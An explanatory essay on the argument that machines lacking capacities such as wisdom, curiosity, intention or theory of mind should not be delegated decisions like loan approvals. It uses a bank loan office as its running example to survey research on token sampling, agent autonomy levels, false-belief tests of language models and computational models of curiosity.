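# Whether Machines Can Have Wisdom, Curiosity or Intentions, and What This Means for Delegating Decisions to Them

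## What is the argument, and what do its words mean?

The argument from missing capacities holds that people should not let machines make certain decisions because machines lack capacities such as curiosity or wisdom. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum put forward an early version, and the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* contains a current one. The machines in question today are mostly language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce their output one piece at a time. The decisions include whether a bank lends to somebody and how a court rules on a case.

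### The argument in steps

In its barest form the argument has three lines:

1. Machines lack capacity C.
2. Deciding, or at least deciding rightfully, requires C.
3. Therefore people may not delegate some decisions to machines.

C is a placeholder for a term such as wisdom or curiosity. Each term gives a different argument, and one argument may succeed where another fails. A decision counts as delegated when a person or institution lets an automated system determine its outcome, wholly or in large part.

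The claim that deciding requires C is the linking premise, because it connects a fact about minds to a rule about permission. On the stronger version of the claim, nothing that lacks C can decide at all. A bank that hands its loan applications to software without C has then stopped making decisions about them, and the objector must still explain why a loan needs a decision in that full sense. The weaker version says that deciding rightfully requires C, so a machine without C can decide but is not entitled to. This version concerns legitimacy, which is separate from accuracy. A passer-by who guessed the right verdict in a trial would still have no authority to deliver it.

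The word "some" in the conclusion also matters, because the linking premise can hold only for certain kinds of decision. A thermostat, for example, doesn't need wisdom to switch the boiler on. Anyone who relies on the premise has to specify which decisions it covers.

The argument fails if machines have C. A claim that machines lack C may also be true of the software a bank runs this year and false of its replacement, and a prohibition based on that claim would lapse with the upgrade. The linking premise does not depend on the current technology, because it is about what decisions require. It therefore applies to people too, and can be tested on cases that involve no machines. If rightful lending requires curiosity, an incurious loan officer has no right to decide either. A town that allots school places by lottery uses a procedure with no mental capacities, and many people find it fair.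 A defender can answer that the townspeople chose the lottery and that a lottery does not judge any child, but then the linking premise has to include those exceptions.

Even if the argument fails, its conclusion may be true for other reasons. A bank could be right to have people decide on loans because the software makes mistakes, or because nobody would be held responsible for those mistakes.

Keshet (2026) makes a related argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He holds that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which means acting in a way that expresses a commitment the agent can answer for. Someone who deliberately deceives another person acts this way, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure does not. Keshet equates this agency with the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. It requires mental states that are about something for the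 agent itself, and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. He argues that language models lack both, so they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

That conclusion concerns praise and blame, so it does not by itself forbid letting a language model decide a loan application. Keshet leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions around the system. A ban would require the further premise that only something that can itself bear responsibility may make the decision. Some will find that premise obvious, but others will reply that a bank can answer for its software just as it already answers for its scoring formula.

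### Four capacities, and two ways to read each

Four capacities come up repeatedly. Theory of mind is "the ability to track the mental states of others" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*), such as their beliefs, wants and knowledge, and to predict their behaviour from them. A loan officer uses it when she realises that an applicant takes "net income" to mean income before tax. Curiosity is a drive to find things out that shapes what one does next. An intention is an aim or plan that an agent acts on, as opposed to a side effect it merely foresees. For example, a bank that raises its rates to earn more may foresee defaults without intending them. Philosophers use "intentionality" for something else, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. Wisdom is good judgment about what matters and what to do when a problem is ill-defined,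 uncertain or contested.

"Wisdom", "curiosity" and "intention" can each be read in two ways. Suppose a loan office runs a system that checks every file and emails the applicant to ask for any missing payslip. Whether the system is curious depends on which reading of "curiosity" we use.

On the functional reading, the answer depends on what the system can reliably do, whatever it is like inside. One email is weak evidence, since a ten-line script with the rule "no payslip, send email" could send it. It would count for more if the system also followed up oddities that no rule covered, such as an employer whose registered address is a car park. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this kind of reading in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, using "model curiosity" for observable behaviour and attributing no inner state to the model. They classify the questions that chatbots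 ask users. The payslip email would fall under "non-curiosity", because it requests information that the task needs, as does a question like "What format should I use?" A question such as "Why did this happen?" counts as curious, so a system that asked why the applicant's income had halved in March would come closer.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose a stricter test, "computational, not behavioral", based on how the system picks its questions. The system must maintain predictions about how its surroundings respond to its actions, choose actions because the results should improve those predictions, and then update on the results and retain the improvement. The payslip email would pass if the system sent it to improve its predictions, but an identically worded email would fail if the system was only filling in a form. This is still a functional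 reading, because it requires certain internal processes but not experience.

On the inner reading, the system itself must have experience, understanding or concern. The gap in the file would have to bother it. A log of emails, however long, cannot establish that on its own.

Other writers make similar distinctions. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) separate functional or "as-if" descriptions of AI systems from stronger attributions of understanding or intentionality, and treat the move from one to the other as a separate question for each capacity. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) sort mental states by how much they require of a system. Belief and desire can be given a modest account, on which believing something means having an internal state with that content and the right causal role. Consciousness,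 in the sense of subjective experience, requires far more. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that rational deliberation and moral agency are also demanding, so a functional reading may be easier to defend for some capacities than for others.

The double meaning can make the argument invalid without anyone noticing. "Machines lack curiosity" is easiest to believe on the inner reading, but "a good lender needs curiosity" is easiest to believe on the functional reading, since asking the awkward question is what protects the applicant and the bank. If "curiosity" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to keep to one reading throughout. If they choose the functional reading, tests can refute the claim that machines lack the capacity. If they choose the inner reading, they have to support the linking premise by explaining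 why an applicant is entitled to a lender with an inner life.

### How a language model produces an answer

Much of the dispute depends on what happens inside these systems between a question and an answer. A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann note that a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The program then picks a token, appends it to the context and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

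The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across huge collections of text, and later tune it towards responses that human raters prefer. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so the model is, as Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, a fixed map from context to next-token probabilities. When the applicant sends in the payslip, the context grows and the probabilities change, but the function that computes them stays the same.

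A setting known as temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. For an option *i* with score *z* and a temperature *T*, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the loan model has only three possible outputs: "approve", "refer" (to a human officer) and "refuse", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "approve" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 67 percent. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, which raises the probability of "approve" to about 87 percent.

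| Output | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| Refer | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| Refuse | 0 | 9% | 2% |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The applicant is the same in both columns. A bank that ran the same file a hundred times at temperature 1 could expect about 67 approvals, 24 referrals and 9 refusals. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a program that samples may pick a lower-scoring option because those options keep some probability. But as the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top option and the selection becomes deterministic, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026). This file would then be approved every time.

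Engineers can also exclude unlikely options altogether. One common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent at temperature 1, "approve" and "refer" together reach 91 percent, so the method drops "refuse" and leaves the other two at about 73 and 27 percent. A general setting for text generation has reduced the applicant's risk of outright refusal from one in eleven to zero.

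A real model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and its answers are seldom one word long. Reasoning models also produce intermediate text before they answer. The scores for "approve" and "refuse" then depend on all the text sampled so far, so two runs on the same file can diverge at an early word and end in opposite results.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes the core of an AI agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a database, and let it act over many steps. The model outputs a line that calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model uses that result to produce its next line. In the loan office, the agent might fetch a credit record, email the applicant about the payslip, compare the figures, and then move money by entering the sampled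 word "approve" in the bank's ledger.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "AI agent". They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside Anthropic's, which emphasizes models that direct their own processes and use of tools. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent more plainly as compound software that contains at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions there.

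An agent in this engineering sense need not have intentions in any sense a philosopher would accept. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some people deny artificial agents can form true intentions, and for practical purposes they use "intention" broadly to mean an impetus to act. Keshet means much more by agency. A bank can buy an "agent" from a software company without anyone having shown that it is an agent in his sense.

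### Degrees of delegation

The loan office can hand over more or less of its work. The system may advise, recommending a refusal while an officer decides. It may decide subject to review, so the refusal takes effect unless an officer overrules it, perhaps because the applicant has complained. Or it may decide alone, with nobody at the bank looking at the case before or after.

There are finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs approval, and an observer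 can do little more than watch. In the loan office, the user is the bank's officer, so the scale leaves out the applicant, who has the most to lose.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple chore. So however well the loan system performs, the bank still has to choose how much to hand over to it, and the linking premise, if sound, limits that choice.

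How strictly a requirement of wisdom limits delegation depends on how much is delegated. Someone may hold that a rightful refusal requires wisdom and still let a system without wisdom give advice, because the officer is expected to supply it. The same person might object to the system deciding alone and be unsure about letting it decide subject to an officer's review. The formal arrangement also does not always match the real one. An officer who signs two hundred recommendations a day without opening a file still formally makes the decisions, but has largely let the system make them.

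## Can a machine tell what other people believe?

Suppose an applicant emails her payslip to an address that the bank closed last month. She wrongly believes that the bank has it. A loan officer with a theory of mind works out why she hasn't sent it again and tells her that it never arrived. Psychologists have tested for this ability since the 1980s with stories about people who hold false beliefs, and AI researchers now test language models with similar stories.

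### The false-belief task

Keller and Eisenmann trace the task to a 1983 study by Wimmer and Perner of how children come to understand other people's beliefs. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the experimenter asks the child where the first person will look for it. Children usually learn to answer correctly between the ages of four and six.

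Language models get the story as text. In one version, from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), by Trott, Taylor and colleagues, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage stops at "David thinks the wine is in the". The right word is "garage", since David did not see the move. A reader who keeps track only of the wine would answer "fridge". The story gives David a false belief because otherwise a reader could answer correctly from the wine's location alone.

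A subject can still answer "garage" by following a cruder rule, such as naming the first place in the story. Trott and colleagues therefore include versions in which the first character is present for the move, which makes the new location the right answer. They also vary which place the story mentions first and last. To show that its answer depends on what the character saw, a subject has to be right both when the character is present and when the character is absent.

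Another type, the "unexpected contents" task, uses a misleading container. Someone finds a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Only the reader knows about the popcorn, so the reader should answer that the finder expects chocolate.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski circulated a paper titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. Kosinski gave the tasks to 11 models and compared the results with earlier studies of children. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Bubeck and colleagues went further and credited GPT-4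 with "a very advanced theory of mind".

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), one of the first objections, appeared in the same month as Kosinski's original paper. Ullman made small changes to the tasks that removed the false belief. In one, the bag is transparent, so the finder can see the popcorn whatever the label says. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed this version and many similar ones. Ullman concluded that whatever these models contain is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". The result showed that a model can pass the standard story without following what the character sees. It did not refute Kosinski's later figure for GPT-4, which was a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

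*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) offers a second explanation for the failures. The study altered the transparent-container stories a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. Models often failed to infer that a person who looks at a see-through container recognises what is in it. When the story stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Those errors came from a gap in the models' knowledge of transparent containers, which is a different fault from being unable to represent a belief. The distinction wouldn't help an applicant whom a bank's system misjudges, but it means that the failures don't prove the capacity is missing.

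In a broader comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B tests of false beliefs, hints, irony and social blunders. People and models scored close to the maximum on false beliefs, according to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*. GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony, while the other two models did worse than people. On blunders, where a speaker offends someone without realising it, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did badly and LLaMA2-70B matched or beat the human participants. But LLaMA2-70B's result may reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance, since a model that always answers "she didn't know" gets full marks if the speaker in every story is unaware of the offence.

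Critics also suspected that GPT-4 had memorised answers, because Strachan and colleagues drew on published tests that were probably in its training data. Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of stories, ToMBench, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, also wrote new questions, about nested beliefs such as "I think that you believe that she knows", but GPT-4 matched adults overall and outscored them at six levels of nesting. The article appeared in January 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

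Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggesting that language models be tested the way researchers test animals. Before concluding that an ape understands other minds, those researchers try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and gather evidence from several kinds of test. Kosinski had included some controls, but Pang and colleagues thought he had not ruled out enough alternatives.

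### How far word patterns go

The most obvious simpler explanation is that a model has picked up from its training text how stories in which somebody misses an event tend to continue. Trott and colleagues tested how far this goes by measuring the probabilities that 41 open-weight models gave to the two possible endings. (The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights, so anyone can run and inspect it.) For the wine story, the measure is:

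$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{garage}) - \log p(\text{fridge})$$

A positive value means the model favours "garage". A model that tracks what David knows should give a positive value when he was out and a negative one when he watched. Trott and colleagues used 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. They already had answers from 613 people.

In 14 of the 41 models, the odds shifted reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. The best models, variants of OLMo 2 13B, favoured the right place in 74.5 percent of passages. The models averaged 56.4 percent, not much better than chance, and people scored about 82.7 percent.

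*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that comparing models with people can also help show where people's ability comes from. If a model's word probabilities fully predicted people's answers, people could in principle learn the skill from exposure to language alone. But for all 41 models, Trott and colleagues found that what the character saw still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the word probabilities. This suggests that people also rely on something else, such as other experience or an innate ability.

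They found the opposite for a subtler effect. Both people and models favoured the original place more strongly when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it had the character look for the object. People often write "she thinks" about someone who is mistaken, and a reader can learn that association from text. The effect in people fell in the middle of the range for the models, so word patterns could account for all of it.

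These models are fairly small and date from 2023 and 2024. Trott and colleagues tested five families (Pythia, Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5) and left out the leading commercial systems. Accuracy rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in size, so 74.5 percent is a poor guide to how well the best models of 2026 would do. Even if word patterns explain the results, the models could still be attributing beliefs, because one way to predict "garage" in the right stories and "fridge" in the others is to keep track of what David saw.

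### Right answers from wrong beliefs

A single answer reveals little about how a model represents the rest of a story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob did not see the move, so he should think that Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

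Bawatneh and colleagues therefore had models write out all the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories from ToMBench. They scored the lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed beliefs that are right) with recall (the share of beliefs in the answer key that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model lists ten beliefs, gets eight right and covers eight of the sixteen in the answer key, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 62 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average in the test, which was almost the same at 61.63 percent. The other models were GPT-5, which took only the second part of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and seven open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

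The models identified plain facts more reliably than they identified who believed them. In the second part, they were given the beliefs and had to label them. They correctly labelled information as private, shared or public between 56 and 75 percent of the time. Bawatneh and colleagues also found stories where a model answered every question correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened in their absence. Gemma 3 27B produced the second-best belief lists of the nine models compared but gave the worst answers.

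The scores are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, and its lists scored only 72.88 percent when the researchers checked them against human annotations of 21 other stories. GPT-5 judged whether a listed belief matched one in the key. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.3 70B, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The mismatches between answers and beliefs are therefore more informative than the figure of 62 percent.

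### Predicting people and adapting to them

A loan system could correctly answer "yes" if someone asked whether the applicant believes that the bank has her payslip. It could then send her a message that reads "We are waiting for your documents", which she would ignore, because she thinks she has sent them. Riemer and colleagues argued in 2024 that benchmarks miss failures like this one. They call the ability to track or predict other people's mental states and behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to act sensibly on those predictions "functional" theory of mind. (Despite the names, both fall under the functional reading.)

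In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues tested the second ability with a game of Schelling points, which are options that stand out enough for people to settle on them without communicating. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

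The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. If both know the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cloth. If neither knows anything about the other, Rocca and colleagues expect "bicycle", the only word with no link to either job.

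They ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others, including Gemma 3 and 4, Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 20 to 30 percent of the games in which one player knew more. That is better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick a particular word once in sixteen games. The better-informed player was usually at fault. For example, the tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew about him. When neither player knew anything, almost all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. In many lost games, the models had correctly stated what each player knew in their written reasoning, the same failure that Riemer and colleagues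 describe.

Rocca and colleagues had no human players, so it is unclear whether people would settle on "bicycle" either. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, which may have helped it play them.

A second test does include people. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models give characters particular beliefs by moving them and objects around a simulated building. In one task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then take the laptop to reception. Harder goals combine up to three such situations or involve beliefs about beliefs.

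For every goal, Slater and colleagues also wrote an ordinary story with questions, so each model faced the same situation as a reader and as an actor. The percentages below are calculated from their results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass the reading version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

| Subject | Version dates from | Passed as reader | Passed as actor |
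|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | not tested | 55% |

Among the 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best reader but one of the weaker actors, so a bank that chose its system by reading scores would have chosen badly. Riemer and colleagues' criticism is correct for that model and the two larger Claude models, but not for GPT-5, which did about equally well in both roles and was the only model to outperform the human participants.

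The human figure should be interpreted cautiously, because the 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot. Their results also varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Slater and colleagues think the models' greater sensitivity to setting may be a sign that they rely on associations between words. Unlike bank customers, the simulated characters also go wherever they are sent and believe whatever they see.

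### Does persuasion count as evidence?

Slater and colleagues left out persuasion by conversation, which others have tested. A high success rate alone is weak evidence of theory of mind, even though changing people's minds appears to require some idea of what they believe. A leaflet can persuade thousands of readers without representing what any of them believes. A language model that can produce a dozen plausible reasons in seconds might win over more people than a human expert does, simply because one of the dozen usually works. A low success rate is also weak evidence that a machine lacks theory of mind, because a speaker can know exactly what a sceptic believes and still fail to persuade him.

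Persuasion would be stronger evidence that a model can tell what people believe if it depended on the listener's beliefs. An experimenter could give the model two listeners who differ only in what they already know and check whether it picks different facts for each. She could also misinform the model about a listener and see whether it becomes less persuasive.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a control of this kind in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The model's opponents are programs, some of which form explicit beliefs about the other player's next move. The researchers know those beliefs exactly and can compare them with the model's reports.

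GPT-5.4, a later model than the GPT-5 that Slater and colleagues tested, was much better at using an opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. When Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent actually believed, the share of its choices that matched the best available move rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent, though this comparison covered only six matches. In 24 other matches, it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, and its reports of them were less accurate than a fixed answer of fifty-fifty. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played better against a familiar type of opponent after training on past games, but its belief reports remained less accurate than the fixed answer. A system could likewise become more persuasive without learning what its listeners believe.

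### Reliability and the inner reading

On the functional reading, the best current models can sometimes tell what other people believe. GPT-5 can plan moves that leave Olivia with a specific false belief, and it does so more often than the people in the same experiment. But the models' record is uneven, and the functional reading requires reliability. They do best when the text states who was present and who knows what, and worse when they have to infer this from someone's behaviour or remember that another party lacks information they have.

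In a loan office, the second kind of case is common. A bounced email leaves a trace in the records, from which a model can infer that the applicant is mistaken. But no record shows that she has misunderstood "net income", so the system has to detect a possible misunderstanding from an odd figure on the form and then ask her a question she will understand. A bank would have to test its own system on cases like that, because scores on stories about wine or on simulated laptops would not show how well the system handles them.

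None of this settles the inner reading, because all these experiments score words or moves, and a system could in principle produce the same ones without understanding what it is for the applicant to believe something. Slater and colleagues state that their results do not reveal how similar the underlying processes are to those of people. Research into the models' internals would help with that question, and might find a component that keeps track of where David thinks the wine is. But that would be a discovery about what the component does, and someone who holds the inner reading could accept it and still deny that the model understands David. (Whether a bank owes its applicants that kind of understanding is a separate, moral question.)

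Failing false-belief tasks does not prove a lack of understanding either. The people in Slater and colleagues' experiment failed 45 percent of them, but nobody would conclude that they have no understanding of other minds. We believe they have it for other reasons, such as their likeness to ourselves. If their low score does not count against them on the inner reading, GPT-5's higher score cannot by itself show that it understands.

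## Can a machine be curious?

A loan system that could work out what an applicant believes would still need something to make it look for facts missing from her file. In people, curiosity often does this. Computer scientists have been building an artificial version of curiosity since the early 1990s, and whether today's language models are curious depends partly on how much of that version a machine needs to count as curious.

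### From a drive to a reward

In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne described curiosity as a drive set off by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. As Amayuelas and colleagues summarise his account, these create conflict or uncertainty, which raises a person's arousal. People try to keep their arousal at a comfortable level. When it is too high, they look for information that will settle the uncertainty, as a loan officer might after noticing that an applicant's employer has its registered address in a car park. When it is too low, they look for stimulation.

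In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into a reward for learning programs. Such a program has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action. In the simplest version, the program earns more reward the worse its prediction turns out to be, so it learns to seek out whatever it cannot yet predict. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write this reward as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

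$$r_t = -\log p(s_t)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the observation *s* before it happened. An observation with a probability of 1 scores zero, and one with a probability of 1/8 scores three bits, using base-2 logarithms.

Schmidhuber's reward formula keeps the behaviour that Berlyne's drive produces but leaves out the arousal. A program that uses the formula could therefore count as curious on the functional reading. The inner reading requires that the program be bothered by gaps in its knowledge, and the formula gives no reason to think it is.

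### The noisy television

A well-known flaw of rewarding prediction error is that it can lead a program to seek out random noise. Imagine a program that can either explore a maze or watch a television that shows such noise. Its error in the maze falls with each visit as it learns the layout, but its error at the television stays at 0.5 however long it watches, because noise can't be predicted.

| Visit | Error in the maze | Error at the screen | Fall in error, maze | Fall in error, screen |
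|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

A program rewarded for its error starts in the maze, where the error is 0.8, because the error at the screen is only 0.5. On the second visit the error in the maze falls to 0.4, so the program goes to the screen and stays there, receiving a reward of 0.5 each time but learning nothing.

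Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in prediction error, or "learning progress". The program then gets rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the maze and none from the screen. It stays in the maze until it has little left to learn there, then moves on to anything else it can still get better at predicting. In a bank, the equivalent of the screen might be the account of an applicant who gambles. Its balance changes unpredictably, so a system rewarded for error would keep opening it.

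Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the expected surprise of an observation is the sum of two quantities:

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{information gain} + \text{noise}$$

Information gain is how much an observation reveals about how the environment works. Noise is the randomness that would remain even for someone who knew perfectly how it works. Each toss of a coin you already know is fair carries one bit of surprise, all of it noise. Ideally the reward would be information gain alone, but computing that means weighing every way the environment might work, which is usually intractable.

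Learning progress is also harder to estimate than error, and rewarding it doesn't always work better. In WorldLLM, a system that uses a language model to write and revise hypotheses about its environment, rewarding prediction error worked best. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the weaker result for learning progress to problems with estimating it. Rewarding error works well in environments with little randomness, because the agent doesn't get stuck watching things it can't learn to predict.

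### Five conditions for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, base their computational test of curiosity on this tradition. The full test has five conditions, and they suggest ways to check the first four from behaviour in systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
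| Update from interaction | The predictions improve during the task because of what the system observes | Compare its errors on new cases with those of a copy that did not see the observations |
| Act to learn | The system chooses actions because it expects the results to improve its predictions | Offer two equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one, then switch off the curiosity signal and see whether the preference disappears |
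| Retain the improvement | What the system learns outlasts its context window | Clear the context but keep the stored memory, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | The system comes up with the question itself | None proposed |

A system that meets the first four criteria is curious about a subject that somebody has given it. The fifth applies only to what they call open-ended curiosity.

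Their example is an agent that studies a new material. One kind of agent generates various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context, without knowing which experiment would be most informative. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every experiment it could run, and picks the experiment that would best distinguish between them. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

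Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents are of the first kind and explore by chance. Sampling varies their actions, but their weights stay fixed while they work. Some developers add a "curiosity" bonus in training, but they compute it from how unusual the model's own responses are. This encourages varied sentences without giving the system any information about how the world responds. Other systems store notes on past failures or build up a library of useful code. These change what the agent does next, but no component scores the agent's predictions, so it cannot choose an action based on what it would learn from the result.

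None of this shows that machines can't be curious. By the same standard, WorldLLM meets the first four conditions without any change to its weights. AutoDiscovery also comes close to meeting the fifth. It records a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards its search when that belief shifts a lot. People supply the datasets, but the system chooses which questions to investigate.

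Amayuelas and colleagues also limit their claim. They base their verdicts on published designs, and for opaque systems they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, so such systems may still have it. This is a significant concession because the inner workings of large language models are opaque. A fixed function can still link "employer registered at a car park" to "look up the employer", and it might do so by estimating what the search would reveal. The general claim that current agents explore by chance therefore goes beyond the evidence.

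The fourth condition is also debatable as part of a definition. Someone with severe amnesia can be curious about what is in a drawer, even if she will forget it by evening. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful, but curiosity may not require it.

### Learning within the context window

The main alternative view is that language models already learn during a task. An agent's predictions get better as it reads the replies to its questions. Some researchers interpret this "in-context learning" as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model narrows down which familiar situation from its training it is in. If so, the kind of improvement Schmidhuber wanted to reward happens in every long conversation.

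Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, but not the third or fourth. They argue that it fails the third because the agent picks its actions to complete the task rather than to improve its predictions, and that it fails the fourth because the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. In their view, no change of prompt or sampling method can fix either problem. That is a strong claim about the third condition, since telling the agent to ask the most informative question might change which actions it picks. They could use their own test to settle whether it does.

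Elmoznino and colleagues tried to meet the third condition by training a separate program to choose actions that help a frozen in-context learner, which required a reward for learning progress. The classic reward compares how well a model predicts an observation before and after learning from it, but the "after" prediction is a problem for an in-context learner because the observation is already in its context. They therefore hid one observation at a time and measured its value by how much worse the model became at predicting what came later.

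This measure gives wrong results when actions change the state of the environment. In a maze, knowing your position helps you predict your position after the next step, and the measure counts that help as learning even if you learn nothing new about the layout. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward they could build from a finite number of the model's predictions avoids such errors in every environment.

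In a simpler class of problems, the result of each action depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the world. The error in these problems disappears as the sequence of observations gets longer, and the trained programs explored well in controlled experiments. Interviewing a loan applicant seems closer to this class than to a maze, because her employer and income stay the same whichever question comes first, although the order can affect her patience. A system that chooses informative questions therefore seems feasible for a bank, but it would need something more to retain what it learns from one applicant to the next.

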